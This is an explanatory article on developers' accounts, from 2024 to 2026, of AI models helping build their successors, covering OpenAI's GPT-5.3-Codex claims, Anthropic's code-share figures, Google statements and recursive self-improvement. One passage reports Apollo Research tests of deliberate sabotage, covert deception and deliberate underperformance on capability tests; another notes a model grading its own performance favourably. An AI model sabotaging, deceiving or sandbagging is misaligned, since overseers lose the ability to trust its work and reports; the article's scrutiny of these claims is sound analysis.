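# Developers' accounts of AI models helping to build their successors, 2024–2026

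## What it means for a model to help build its successor

Large language models are programs that generate text and computer code. A few companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic (the developer of Claude), compete to make the most capable ones, which the industry calls frontier models. Making such a model is mostly software work. Engineers write programs that gather text, run thousands of processors for weeks and test the resulting model. As the models became good at programming, developers began using them for this work too, and in late 2024 the companies started publishing claims about it.

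Claims that bear on whether AI models help to build their successors cover very different things. In October 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, a figure that includes code for every Google product. In February 2026 OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) described a single model as "instrumental in creating itself". In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported. That finding concerns how fast the models improve, regardless of who or what wrote the code. A successor here means any later model from the same developer, including the finished version of a model whose early versions helped to build it.

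### How developers make a frontier model

Developers start by collecting web pages, books and code as training data, removing duplicates and junk, and deciding how much of each type to include. An existing model can write the software for this, grade documents for quality, and produce synthetic text where human-written text is scarce. People choose which sources to use, which licences to pay for, what to exclude, and how much synthetic text to include.

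Pretraining comes next. The model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine its output, and pretraining adjusts them until the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) well. Write θ for the weights and x₁, x₂, … for the tokens of a text. The training code computes a loss,

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁),

which is large when the model gave the true next token a low probability, and then moves the weights a small distance in the direction that lowers it: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η sets the size of the move. Developers use more elaborate versions of this rule, but the point carries over. A model that helps with pretraining does not edit θ by hand. Its help reaches the weights through the text, the training code, or settings such as η. It can write faster code for the processors, watch the loss for odd jumps, and run small trial trainings to compare designs. People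 still fix the size of the model and the computing budget, and they pick the trial results that deserve a full-scale run.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the training code shifts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a program that runs tests, a person, or another model. An existing model can write the tasks, supply sample answers and do the scoring, which gives it a more direct influence on the successor's weights than fixing a bug would. Its errors in this work also affect those weights. People decide what behaviour to reward and watch for models that have learned to satisfy the grader without doing the task.

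Evaluation measures the resulting model on benchmarks (fixed sets of scored problems) and on tests for dangerous abilities. Models can write tests, run them and read through the output. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains that the company already uses one copy of Claude to judge whether another completed a coding session without needing correction. This is cheap and fast, though a judge from the same family may miss the same errors as the model it grades. People still decide what to test for and how bad a result must be to delay a release.

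Deployment puts the model on servers for customers to use. A model can help allocate processors, trace faults and keep response times short. People set the release date and the safeguards, and decide who gets access.

All of this depends on the software that keeps the machines working, and some of the most concrete accounts concern that software. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time, isolated an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic would have expected the work to take two to three days. The example is the company's own, and the time saved is an estimate.

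Anthropic divides model development into engineering (writing the code, setting up the infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (deciding which experiments to run and interpreting the results). It compares the division of labour to the stages of a career, in which junior employees carry out tasks specified by others, more experienced ones are given a goal and find the method, and the most senior decide which problems deserve attention. Anthropic says Claude handles the junior work in both fields and much of the work of finding methods for a given goal, but that "large performance gaps persist" in choosing the goals. Even in the company's April 2026 showcase, where Claude agents designed every experiment on an open problem in AI safety, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric.

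### What "itself" can refer to

The statement that a model "helped to build itself" has at least three readings. In the narrowest, the model did something that changed its own weights or its successor's, for example by working on data, training code or reinforcement-learning tasks.

However, customers rarely use the weights alone. Developers sell them inside a harness, the software that gives a model tools, files and instructions, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code. A better harness can raise an unchanged model's scores, so improving the harness improves the product. OpenAI uses the name "Codex" for both the product and the models made for it, which blurs the distinction between them. The company writes that Codex accelerated its own development, and gives examples ranging from debugging the training run to adapting the harness and adjusting server capacity. Ars Technica's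 *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) called the headline version of this claim, "Codex built itself", an overstatement and noted that other software firms already used AI for similar jobs.

The loosest reading includes work on the company's other software, such as billing pages and the interface that connects customers' programs to the model. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of interface errors by a factor of a thousand. Such fixes make the service more reliable but do not change the next model's weights. Company-wide counts of merged code (code accepted into the shared codebase) include both this work and training code, so a high share of AI-written code does not by itself show how much the AI contributed to the model.

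### Predecessors and early versions

The helper is usually a predecessor, a finished model that the staff use while they make the next one. But an early version of a model can also help finish that same model, because training takes long enough and produces enough usable saved states along the way. OpenAI said the GPT-5.3-Codex team used earlier versions of the model to improve the training and support the deployment of later ones.

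By the time an early version of a model is good enough to be useful, its developer has made most of the decisions about data and design and used much of the computing budget, so the early version can affect only the remaining training, the tests, the harness and the launch. OpenAI did not specify which part of the training its early versions helped to debug. A predecessor, by contrast, is available from the start of the project and can contribute to all of it.

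The two also differ in what outsiders can check. Anyone with an account can test a released predecessor and judge whether it could have done the work its developer describes, but nobody outside the company can test an early version or a finished model that the developer keeps to itself. Finished models of this kind matter more than they used to. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the systems behind the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic were unreleased internal models.

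### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems design and build more capable successors, which then do the same. In its full form, no human takes part. Anthropic defines the endpoint as a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor".

In recursive self-improvement, each successor is also better at thinking of improvements, so each round of development can shorten the next. A better compiler makes every later program faster, including the next compiler, but people still have to think of the improvements. If the first generation takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total time (12 + 6 + 3 + …) never exceeds 24 months, however many generations follow. Real development would run into limits well before that, since training takes computing power and good ideas may get harder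 to find. Anthropic expects that under full recursive self-improvement, the supply of computing power, or the speed at which AI systems find ways to use it more efficiently, would determine the pace.

No developer claims to have a model that can build its successor alone. Anthropic wrote that "we are not there yet" and that this outcome was not inevitable. It described three possible futures, in which the trend stalls, AI does much of the development while people set directions and judge results, or AI systems build their successors alone. It thought the second was the most likely. In September 2026, the company reported that Claude was not working fully autonomously in any area of research and development that it had measured. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that full autonomy would have required identifying a problem, working out what to do about it, developing and testing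 a solution, and putting it into use with no human involved. OpenAI has described "strong progress" towards the lesser goal of a model that can advance deep learning research by March 2028.

AI can have a large effect on research without fully automating it. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument had overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before full automation. If AI doubles the speed of research while people remain in charge, the next dangerous capability still arrives in half the time.

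### Four steps from code to better models

Between "AI writes our code" and "AI is speeding up AI" lie four separate claims, each with its own sort of evidence:

1. Models write code. A company can count the lines.
2. Staff produce more. This takes a comparison with the same people working without AI.
3. Research goes faster. The measure would be useful findings per month, which are hard to count.
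4. Models improve faster. Benchmark scores over time can show this, provided the benchmarks track real ability.

The share of code a model writes does not measure how much work gets done. If a model writes 80% of the lines and the total stays the same, the staff may have exchanged typing for reviewing. The total can also rise more than the value does, because people write things they would once have skipped when code is easier to produce, and machine-written code can be wordy. Anthropic concedes that its own count of lines per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Gains in speed can also exceed gains in value. Participants in a survey by METR (2026) reported a median threefold change in speed from AI tools, but put the change in the value of their work at 1.4 to 2 times.

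More output per person does not necessarily mean faster research, because AI speeds up only some research tasks. Engineers call this constraint Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of a job becomes s times as fast and the rest does not change, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. A researcher who spends 40% of the time coding and now codes ten times as fast would work about 1.6 times as fast overall, and even instantaneous coding would raise that only to about 1.7. The remaining time goes on waiting for experiments to run, interpreting them and arguing about what to try next. Anthropic says it has already seen this effect, with human code review as the new bottleneck. Estimating research output from the amount of code produced therefore requires further assumptions. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, concluded that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's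 researchers, but he had to assume that a new line of code was as good as an old one, and some of his colleagues disagreed with him.

Faster research may also fail to make models improve faster. The easy discoveries may be gone, so that twice the research effort produces only as much progress as before. Models can also improve faster for reasons unrelated to AI help, such as a jump in computing power or one good idea from a human researcher. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. This finding does not establish whether people or AI did the research behind the acceleration. To credit AI with a speed-up, an assessor has to rule out the other causes, as METR tried to do for Anthropic's training compute.

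Little of the public evidence covers the upper steps. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that benchmark scores may not reflect how far real AI research has been automated, or the consequences of that automation. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), observes that outsiders depend almost entirely on patchy information that companies release voluntarily.

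### The main claims, October 2024 to November 2026

Developers make these claims in launch posts, essays, investor filings and system cards, which are documents released with a new model that describe its abilities and risks. thezvi relays an estimate from one of Anthropic's system cards in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and comments on the company's share prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's August 2026 report.

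| Date | Developer | Claim | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Google | AI generates more than a quarter of new code, which engineers then review | Chief executive's statement to investors |
| May 2025 | Google | AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that runs on Gemini models, cut Gemini's training time by 1% | Task with a measured result |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex was "instrumental in creating itself" | Launch post by OpenAI |
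| March 2026 | Anthropic | Research staff put their output with Claude Mythos Preview at about 4 times their output without AI (median of 130) | Staff poll, published by Anthropic |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Mythos Preview made a small model's training code about 52 times as fast; Claude Opus 4 had reached about 3 times in May 2025 | Task with a measured result, published by Anthropic |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Claude wrote more than 80% of merged code | Count of code, published by Anthropic |
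| April to June 2026 | Anthropic | The typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024 | Count of code, published by Anthropic |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | Catastrophic risk from automated research was low for its models of 15 July | Safety report, reviewed by METR |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Claude "leads" 26% of AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February | Company index, reported by Mint |
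| September 2026 | Anthropic | Speed-up of at least 1.5 times | Claude Opus 5.5 system card, relayed by thezvi |
| By early November 2026 | Anthropic | Speed-up of 1.7 times | Claude Haiku 5.5 system card, reported by Infobae |
| October 2026 | Anthropic | "Closing the loop" is central to the business plan | Share prospectus, as thezvi reads it |
| 5 November 2026 | Anthropic, assessed by METR | Models improve about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 | Outside assessment, reported by Infobae |

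## What OpenAI and Anthropic said at product launches

OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as "instrumental in creating itself" in its launch post on 5 February 2026, and listed the jobs it meant. The list is more informative than the slogan because readers can match each job to a stage of development and ask whether the work could have changed the model or only the software and servers around it.

### The jobs OpenAI listed

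OpenAI credits some of the work to "Codex" and some to GPT-5.3-Codex. "Codex" could mean an early version of that model, its predecessor GPT-5.2-Codex, or the product as a whole, so the table below uses OpenAI's wording.

| Job | Stage it served | Named as doing it | Number or comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and debugging the training run | Training | Codex | None |
| Tracking patterns during training, analysing "interaction quality", proposing fixes | Training and evaluation | Codex | None |
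| Building applications that show how the model's behaviour differs from earlier models' | Evaluation | Codex | None |
| Optimising and adapting the harness | Harness | Codex | None |
| Finding context-rendering bugs and the cause of low cache hit rates | Harness and deployment | Codex | None |
| Scaling GPU clusters (groups of processors) as traffic rises and falls | Deployment | GPT-5.3-Codex | None |
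| Writing regex classifiers for the logs of test sessions | Evaluation | GPT-5.3-Codex | Users "happier", with no figures |
| Building data pipelines for the results of alpha testing | Evaluation | GPT-5.3-Codex, with a data scientist | None |
| Summarising those results | Evaluation | Codex | "Under three minutes", with no human time beside it |

Only the work on the training run could directly affect the model's weights. A faulty machine or a bad setting can waste days of a run, so somebody has to watch the loss and the error logs. OpenAI's researchers used Codex for this and to track how the model changed during training. The phrase "interaction quality" suggests that some of this work took place in the later reinforcement-learning phase, because a model in pretraining has no interactions to analyse. OpenAI does not say how many of the proposed fixes its researchers adopted, or what difference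 they made.

Before each step, the harness assembles the text that the model will read, which includes the user's request, the contents of files and the output of earlier commands. A context-rendering bug is a mistake in that assembly. If a file is cut short, for instance, the model will look less capable than it is. The cache problem affected cost and speed. Servers keep the intermediate results for text that a model has already processed and can reuse them when the next request begins with exactly the same text. If a session has reached 50,000 tokens and the user adds 500 more, the servers process only the new 500 when the cache works, but all 50,500 when it fails. Fixing such a problem makes the product faster and cheaper without changing the model's weights.

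OpenAI also said that GPT-5.3-Codex scaled the GPU clusters during the launch. This is the only job on the list that seems to be a continuing duty rather than a response to someone's question. But cloud software has long added and removed servers automatically as demand changes, and OpenAI does not say how much better GPT-5.3-Codex did this than an ordinary program would have.

During alpha testing, when a small group tries an unfinished product, one researcher wanted to know how much more work GPT-5.3-Codex did per turn (one exchange with the user) and how that affected productivity. The model wrote several classifiers using regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text, to estimate how often it asked for clarification, how often users reacted well or badly, and how far each task progressed. It ran them over all the session logs and wrote a report, which concluded that people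 were happier because the agent understood them better, made more progress per turn and asked fewer questions. This was a quick and sensible first look, but the model chose the measure of its own performance, applied it and reported a favourable result. Pattern matching is also a crude way to detect satisfaction, since a pattern that counts "great" as praise will also count "great, now it's broken". OpenAI doesn't mention checking the classifiers against a sample of logs that a person had read.

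A data scientist then worked with the model on new pipelines, the programs that collect and reshape data for analysis, because the alpha results were strange and the standard dashboards did not show enough. OpenAI says Codex summarised the key insights from thousands of data points in under three minutes, the only figure it gives for any of these jobs. It does not say how long it took to build the pipelines, check the summary and decide what to do about it.

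OpenAI credits GPT-5.3-Codex by name only for work on alpha tests and the launch, when the model was complete or nearly so. For the training run, OpenAI credits "early versions" in its opening summary and "Codex", with no version given, in the detailed account. The two statements are compatible, but the detailed account would also be true if GPT-5.2-Codex had done most of the monitoring.

### What "instrumental" would require

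OpenAI calls GPT-5.3-Codex its first model to be instrumental in its own creation. "Instrumental" can mean that the result depended on the model's early versions, or only that they were useful. If the result depended on them, GPT-5.3-Codex would not exist, or would be clearly worse, without their help. For that to be true, the project must have run into at least one problem that OpenAI's staff could not have solved by older means in a reasonable time, and OpenAI describes no such problem. Calling the model the first also implies that OpenAI finished all its earlier models without comparable help.

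The post also makes a more modest claim, that Codex was able to "accelerate its own development". This is easy to believe, since it requires only that the model would have arrived later without the help, but it could describe a small gain or a large one. In a hypothetical 180-day project with 18 days of debugging, halving the debugging time would save nine days, or 5%, while halving the time for all the work would save 90 days. OpenAI gives no information that would show which is closer to the truth.

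OpenAI did not publish a baseline, which would have settled much of this. It could have compared the number of days its staff lost to faults in this training run and in the previous one, or the hours engineers spent on the harness for each model. It also reported no failures. Codex would have greatly changed how OpenAI trains models if it diagnosed 27 of 30 faults correctly, but it might have wasted more time than it saved if it diagnosed only three and sent engineers after false leads on the others. The list of examples would look the same in both cases, since a company picks its successes for a launch post.

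OpenAI says Codex helps its teams in too many ways to list in full, so its real contribution may be larger than the examples suggest. It also says that many of its researchers and engineers describe their jobs as fundamentally different from what they were two months earlier. This is testimony from an unspecified number of people about their working habits, which can change a great deal before output does. But OpenAI also attributes the recent gains in Codex to research projects that ran for months or years across the company, and most of that research must have started before any early version of GPT-5.3-Codex was available.

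### The system card OpenAI published the same day

On launch day, OpenAI also had to state whether the model was capable enough at AI research to need extra safeguards. Its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, includes a capability threshold for "AI self-improvement". The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) defines the High level as equivalent to "a performant mid-career research engineer" and rules out that the model reached it. OpenAI had reached the same conclusion about GPT-5.2-Codex.

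The verdict is based on two evaluations. One of them, Monorepo-Bench, uses OpenAI's internal code. The testers restore the code to its state before a change, describe the change they want, and let the model edit the files. The attempt succeeds only if the edited code passes every hidden test. GPT-5.3-Codex scored close to GPT-5.2-Codex and the general-purpose GPT-5.2 Thinking.

OpenAI-Proof Q&A tests something closer to the claim in the launch post. It consists of 20 real problems that each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day, and some affected the outcome of large training runs. The model gets the code and the records of the run, and has to find and explain the cause of a problem such as an odd training metric or a subtle bug. GPT-5.3-Codex did slightly worse than its predecessor. With 20 problems, each is worth five percentage points, so a small drop means little. But the result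 is no evidence that the new model was better than the old one at diagnosing hard training problems.

This does not contradict the launch post. A model can save engineers time on routine faults even if it fails on the ones that stump a whole team for a day, and it can be useful without being able to replace a mid-career engineer. The word "first" is harder to explain. If GPT-5.2-Codex was about as good at OpenAI's internal coding and debugging tasks, it could presumably have helped with them just as much. The main change may have been that staff handed over more of the work than before, or the model may have improved at something the two tests do not cover.

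The benchmark scores in the launch post give some support to the second explanation. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software engineering, the new model scored 56.8%, barely above its predecessor's 56.4%. The score rose from 64.0% to 77.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests the use of a computer through typed commands, and from 38.2% to 64.7% on OSWorld-Verified, which tests the use of a visual desktop. The new model therefore improved mainly at operating computers, which is a large part of several jobs on OpenAI's list, such as watching a run or resizing a cluster.

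The card also includes tests by Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception. Apollo gave the model short machine-learning tasks and told it to sabotage another model, for instance by training a hidden flaw into it. Counting the best of ten attempts, GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 0.88 out of 1.00, against 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex, and it beat experienced human practitioners. Neither of OpenAI's own self-improvement tests showed this clear gain in a kind of machine-learning engineering. A developer that lets a model debug training and interpret test results, as OpenAI did, relies on the model's honesty as well as its skill. Apollo found low but non-zero rates of covert deception, and found that the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on tests of its abilities, for example in biology or chemistry. OpenAI cautions that the sabotage tasks were short, took place in a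 closed environment and did not test whether the model could hide what it had done.

The two documents were written under different commercial pressures. A launch post sells the product, which encourages large claims about what the model did, while a High rating in a system card brings extra obligations, which encourages a cautious reading of the same abilities. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2, published on 17 November 2026 and quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, named GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model the company had released externally to meet the High threshold for self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Sol, released alongside it, did not meet the threshold. OpenAI had released the model it advertised as having helped to create itself about nine months earlier.

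### Help with coding, and why it might matter

In *OpenAI's Latest AI Was Created Using "Itself," Company Claims*, an article for the technology site Futurism, Landymore asked whether this was the long-awaited arrival of recursive self-improvement and answered "Not quite". He paraphrased OpenAI's claim as saying that the model "helped the human coders with some of their tasks", which he thought might be impressive but was far from machines building new models by themselves.

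This describes the list accurately, since people chose the questions and the model did pieces of the work. But Landymore judges the claim against full autonomy, which OpenAI had not asserted, and "some of their tasks" could mean a little work or a lot.

Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* contains the best reply to Landymore, although it does not address Landymore. It argues that much of the work at a frontier developer is finding optimisations in complicated software, designing and testing training experiments, and building interfaces to the models. A great deal of this is software engineering, which models now do quite well, so a model that helps the coders is helping with a large part of the research. On this view, the automation of AI research will probably arrive as a gradual increase in such help, with no single identifiable event, and a list of dull jobs like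 OpenAI's is what the early stage of recursive self-improvement ought to look like.

The reply is persuasive about why such jobs deserve attention, but less so about how much they contributed in this case. The essay assumes that developers' staff are telling the truth about how much code AI writes, and that most research work reduces to engineering. The second assumption is more doubtful, because some of the remaining work, such as choosing which experiments should get a large share of the computing budget, may determine how fast research proceeds. OpenAI did not publish the share of the work that GPT-5.3-Codex sped up or the size of the speed-up, and Amdahl's law requires both to calculate the overall gain. Landymore is right that the post contains no evidence of a self-sustaining process, but the essay gives good reason not to conclude from this that the model's help was trivial.

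### Claude Code, Cowork and Boris Cherny

Anthropic's claims about software that writes itself mostly concern Claude Code, the harness through which programmers use Claude. In January 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson said that Claude Code had written about 90% of its own code and that the company-wide figure was 70% to 90%, as Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*. Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, had put the share for the rest of the company at "pretty much 100%". The gap suggests that Cherny was speaking loosely, which is a reason to prefer the spokesperson's figure where both exist.

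Even the 90% is hard to interpret without knowing what was counted. It could refer to all the code in the current product or only to what the team had added lately. If a program has 100,000 lines that people wrote and the team adds 100,000 more, of which the model writes 90%, the model has written 90% of the new code but 45% of the total. The figure also depends on how edited code is counted. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the World Economic Forum that month about engineers who let the model write the code and then edit it, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders* (2026). A line that a model drafted and an engineer rewrote could be counted as either the model's or the engineer's.

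Cherny said that Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.5, had written all his code for more than two months, and that he did not make even small edits by hand. He had shipped 22 pull requests one day and 27 the day before. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to shared code, which can range from a single corrected word to an entire feature. If Cherny worked ten hours each day, he had about 24 minutes for each pull request, including the time to decide what he wanted and check the result. That is plausible for small changes with several agents working at once, but it would be worrying for large ones. He did not say how large the changes were or who reviewed the code. A researcher at OpenAI who posts under the name Roon also said that AI wrote all of their code, but gave no numbers.

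These are expert users' reports about their own work, so they are credible evidence that a skilled programmer can stop typing code, but poor evidence about anyone else. Cherny leads the team that makes the product, knows its weaknesses better than any customer, and has an interest in its reputation. He also acknowledged that the technology was still developing. He was replying to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had found that models make subtle conceptual errors, overcomplicate code and leave unused code behind.

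By June 2026 Cherny was claiming more, telling a conference that he had not written a line of code by hand for about eight months and that Claude Code was "100% written by Claude Code" (Fortune, 2026). This doesn't establish a rise from the 90% reported in January, because that figure came from a spokesperson and Cherny was already rounding up then. His new claim was that Claude Code had begun to look for ideas about what to build next in posts on X and on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults (Fortune, 2026). He said he often woke to find that Claude had already acted on several of these ideas, and that it carried out its own security review. If that is right, the model had started to take over a little of the goal-setting that Anthropic elsewhere describes as its weak point, though only for product features, where users complain in public and a bad idea does little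 harm. Asked about recursive self-improvement, Cherny called it "one of the big risks for AI".

Cowork gave the idea of self-written software its widest audience. Anthropic launched it in January 2026 as a version of Claude Code for people who do not program, who can use it to sort files, fill in spreadsheets or draft reports. Cherny wrote that Claude Code had built "all" of it, according to Axios' *Anthropic's viral new work tool wrote itself* (2026). The headline oversimplifies the claim, because Claude Code, an existing product, wrote the code for Cowork. The claim is also weaker elsewhere. In another statement, Cherny said Claude Code had built "pretty much" all of Cowork, and according to Nolan's report of what he told Fortune, the team had built it "largely" with Claude Code.

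Felix Rieseberg, who worked on Cowork, said that building it had taken a week and a half. The team described what it needed, let Claude handle the implementation and steered as it went, spending more time on product and architecture decisions than on writing code. But the team had already built prototypes and explored ideas, and Claude Code supplied much of the foundation, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork was built in under two weeks*, which inferred that Rieseberg was probably referring mainly to the user interface. Cowork was released as an unpolished research preview, at first only for Max plan subscribers who used a Mac. Anthropic soon added protection against deletion because a user had accidentally removed files.

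A week and a half is fast for a commercial product, even one that puts a new interface on existing software. But Anthropic has not given an estimate of how long the same team would have needed without Claude, so Cowork shows that the method works but not how much time it saved.

### Why a tool written by a model is not a model built by a model

Some observers took the launch of Cowork as a sign of recursive self-improvement. VentureBeat described a feedback loop in which AI tools build better AI tools, and quoted an executive at a health-marketing firm who asked whether everyone could agree that a recursive loop had begun. This inference conflates the AI model with the application built around it, which customers buy as one product.

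Claude Code is a harness, an ordinary program that displays text, opens files, asks for permission before it runs a command, and passes requests to a model on Anthropic's servers. When Claude improves parts of Claude Code, the quality of its work may rise, and it can then use the better harness to write a still better one. This loop leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it cannot raise quality beyond what those weights could produce in the best possible harness, and the gains shrink as the harness approaches that point. Further improvement requires training a new model, which takes data, processors and research.

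The claim that Claude Code wrote 90% of itself is therefore about h, and it could be true even in a year when the model did not improve.

Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* points out that AI-written code matters most when it becomes part of the systems that train, evaluate or improve later models. Anthropic's researchers also use Claude Code for training code, so a better harness can speed up their work on the next model. The size of that effect depends on how much of their work is coding and how good the code is, and figures for who wrote the harness measure neither. By Business Standard's criterion, OpenAI's short list is more relevant than Anthropic's high percentages, because it includes debugging an actual training run.

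It also matters who did the design work. The mathematician Irving John Good, who proposed the idea of an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, argued that a machine able to surpass people at every intellectual activity could design better machines, since designing machines is one of those activities. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes the passage and observes that people now associate recursive self-improvement with AI systems' growing ability to produce code without supervision. Producing code is a smaller task than design. According to Rieseberg, Anthropic's staff handled the architecture of Cowork themselves. Cherny's remark that Claude Code now suggests its own features is therefore closer to Good's idea than any figure for the share of code written by AI, though a feature for a coding tool is still far from the design of a model.

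### Google's statements

Logan Kilpatrick, a member of the technical staff at Google DeepMind, made a similar claim in a podcast interview published on 16 September 2026. He said that he saw the first signs of a loop in which AI systems help to build better ones, and that he thought other leading developers were seeing it too. According to Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*, a Romanian news report on the interview, he pointed to the recent Gemini versions, which had come out a few weeks apart. He hoped that the effect would show in Gemini 4 and help Google catch up with some of its competitors.

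The interval between releases is weak evidence of help from AI, because a company can also release models more often by dividing the same progress into smaller steps or running several teams in parallel. Kilpatrick's second suggestion, to look for the effect in the quality of the next major model, is a better test in principle. But he also described Gemini 4 as the largest and most ambitious pretraining run Google had attempted, so any improvement could come from the size of the run.

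Google's Sundar Pichai has since said that the company was "pretty far from the end state" of recursive self-improvement, in an interview that Big Technology used for *Far from RSI?*. He also said that such loops already operated alongside researchers in various parts of model development, with agents working together in a partly automated way. He uses the term more broadly than Anthropic does in its definition of the endpoint, in which no human takes part, so comparisons of the two companies' statements need to allow for the difference.

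Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became head of Google DeepMind in August 2026, told the Financial Times in November that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in the abilities of Google's models (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). He added that Google would keep people in charge because of the risk of losing control. His claim went further than OpenAI's in February, which was about faster work on one model. A gain in capability is the top step of the four from code to better models, and the hardest to establish. The reports of the interview include no measure of how much AI help contributed. Google's parent company, Alphabet, also expected to spend around $205 billion in 2026 on AI infrastructure and related projects, and crediting the models with the improvement would require separating their contribution from the effect of that spending.

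## How much of the code models write

Google and Anthropic have both published figures for the share of their code that AI writes, and at both companies it has risen steeply. Thubron, in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by AI*, put Google's share at 25% in October 2024, 50% in late 2025 and 75% in April 2026. Anthropic says that Claude's share of its code was in the "low single digits" before Claude Code's preview release in February 2025, and more than 80% by May 2026. Anthropic put the share for September at more than 90% in the preliminary prospectus for its stock sale, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

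These percentages do not all measure the same thing.

| Date | Company | AI's share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Google | More than 25% | New code, which engineers then review |
| Late 2025 | Google | 50% | Google's code, as Thubron reports it |
| April 2026 | Google | 75% | Google's code, as Thubron reports it |
| Before February 2025 | Anthropic | Low single digits | Code merged into the codebase |
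| May 2026 | Anthropic | More than 80% | Lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | More than 90% | "Contributions" to the codebase |

If Google used the same definition throughout, the share of its new code that people write fell from 75% to 25% in a year and a half. This could mean that its engineers wrote a third as much code by hand while the total stayed the same, that they wrote as much as before while the total tripled, or something in between.

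Comparing companies is even harder. Thubron also lists Microsoft at 20% to 30%, Robinhood at around 50% and Snap at more than 65%, but warns that some companies count new code while others count shipped code or work done with AI assistance. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in April 2026 that his company's models were "authoring or co-authoring" a share similar to Anthropic's, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI. "Co-authoring" could include changes written almost entirely by a person.

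### How a company decides who wrote a line

The software that stores a codebase records which employee submitted each line, but not whether the employee or a model wrote it, so a company has to work that out from other records. With autocomplete, where a model suggests the next few words or lines for the engineer to accept, the editor can log the accepted characters and compare them with those the engineer typed. Coding agents edit whole files, so the software running them can log each edit, and the company can later match those edits to the lines that reach the shared codebase. A cruder method credits an entire set of changes to the model if the model took part.

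The share of code credited to a model depends heavily on how it is measured. Suppose an engineer asks an agent for a new feature and the agent writes 300 lines. The engineer deletes 50 of them, rewrites another 50 and adds 50 by hand. A build tool then generates 400 lines of supporting code, and the engineer merges all 700 lines. The agent also wrote a 600-line test script, which the engineer ran once and discarded.

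| What the company counts | Calculation | Model's share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's unaltered lines, out of everything merged | 200 / 700 | 29% |
| The same lines, leaving out the build tool's output | 200 / 300 | 67% |
| As above, but crediting the agent with the lines the engineer rewrote | 250 / 300 | 83% |
| As above, but including the discarded script | 850 / 900 | 94% |
| The whole merged change, because the agent took part | 700 / 700 | 100% |

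Anthropic's figure of more than 80% counts lines merged to production, according to a footnote in its essay, so it would not include a script like the one in the example. The company's leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more, but that estimate included scripts and experimental code. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, was still saying "90%-plus" on a podcast in spring 2026, according to Thubron. When the essay came out, The Decoder used the leaders' estimate in its headline, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, although the article also gave the measured figure.

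According to the footnote, the measured figure is too low for two reasons. Anthropic's system for tracing lines to Claude misses some of Claude's work, and the lines it does not trace to Claude include files that other software generated, not just lines people wrote. Suppose that out of 1,000 merged lines, the system traces 810 to Claude and misses another 40 that Claude wrote, while a build tool generated 60 and people wrote 90. The published share would be 81%, but Claude would have written 85% of all the lines and about 90% of those written by either a person or a model.

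Anthropic does not say how large either error is. It also does not explain in the footnote how it counts code when an engineer rewrites Claude's draft, which could make the figure too high. The gaps in tracing make it harder to compare figures over time, because better tracing would raise the published share even if nobody changed how they worked.

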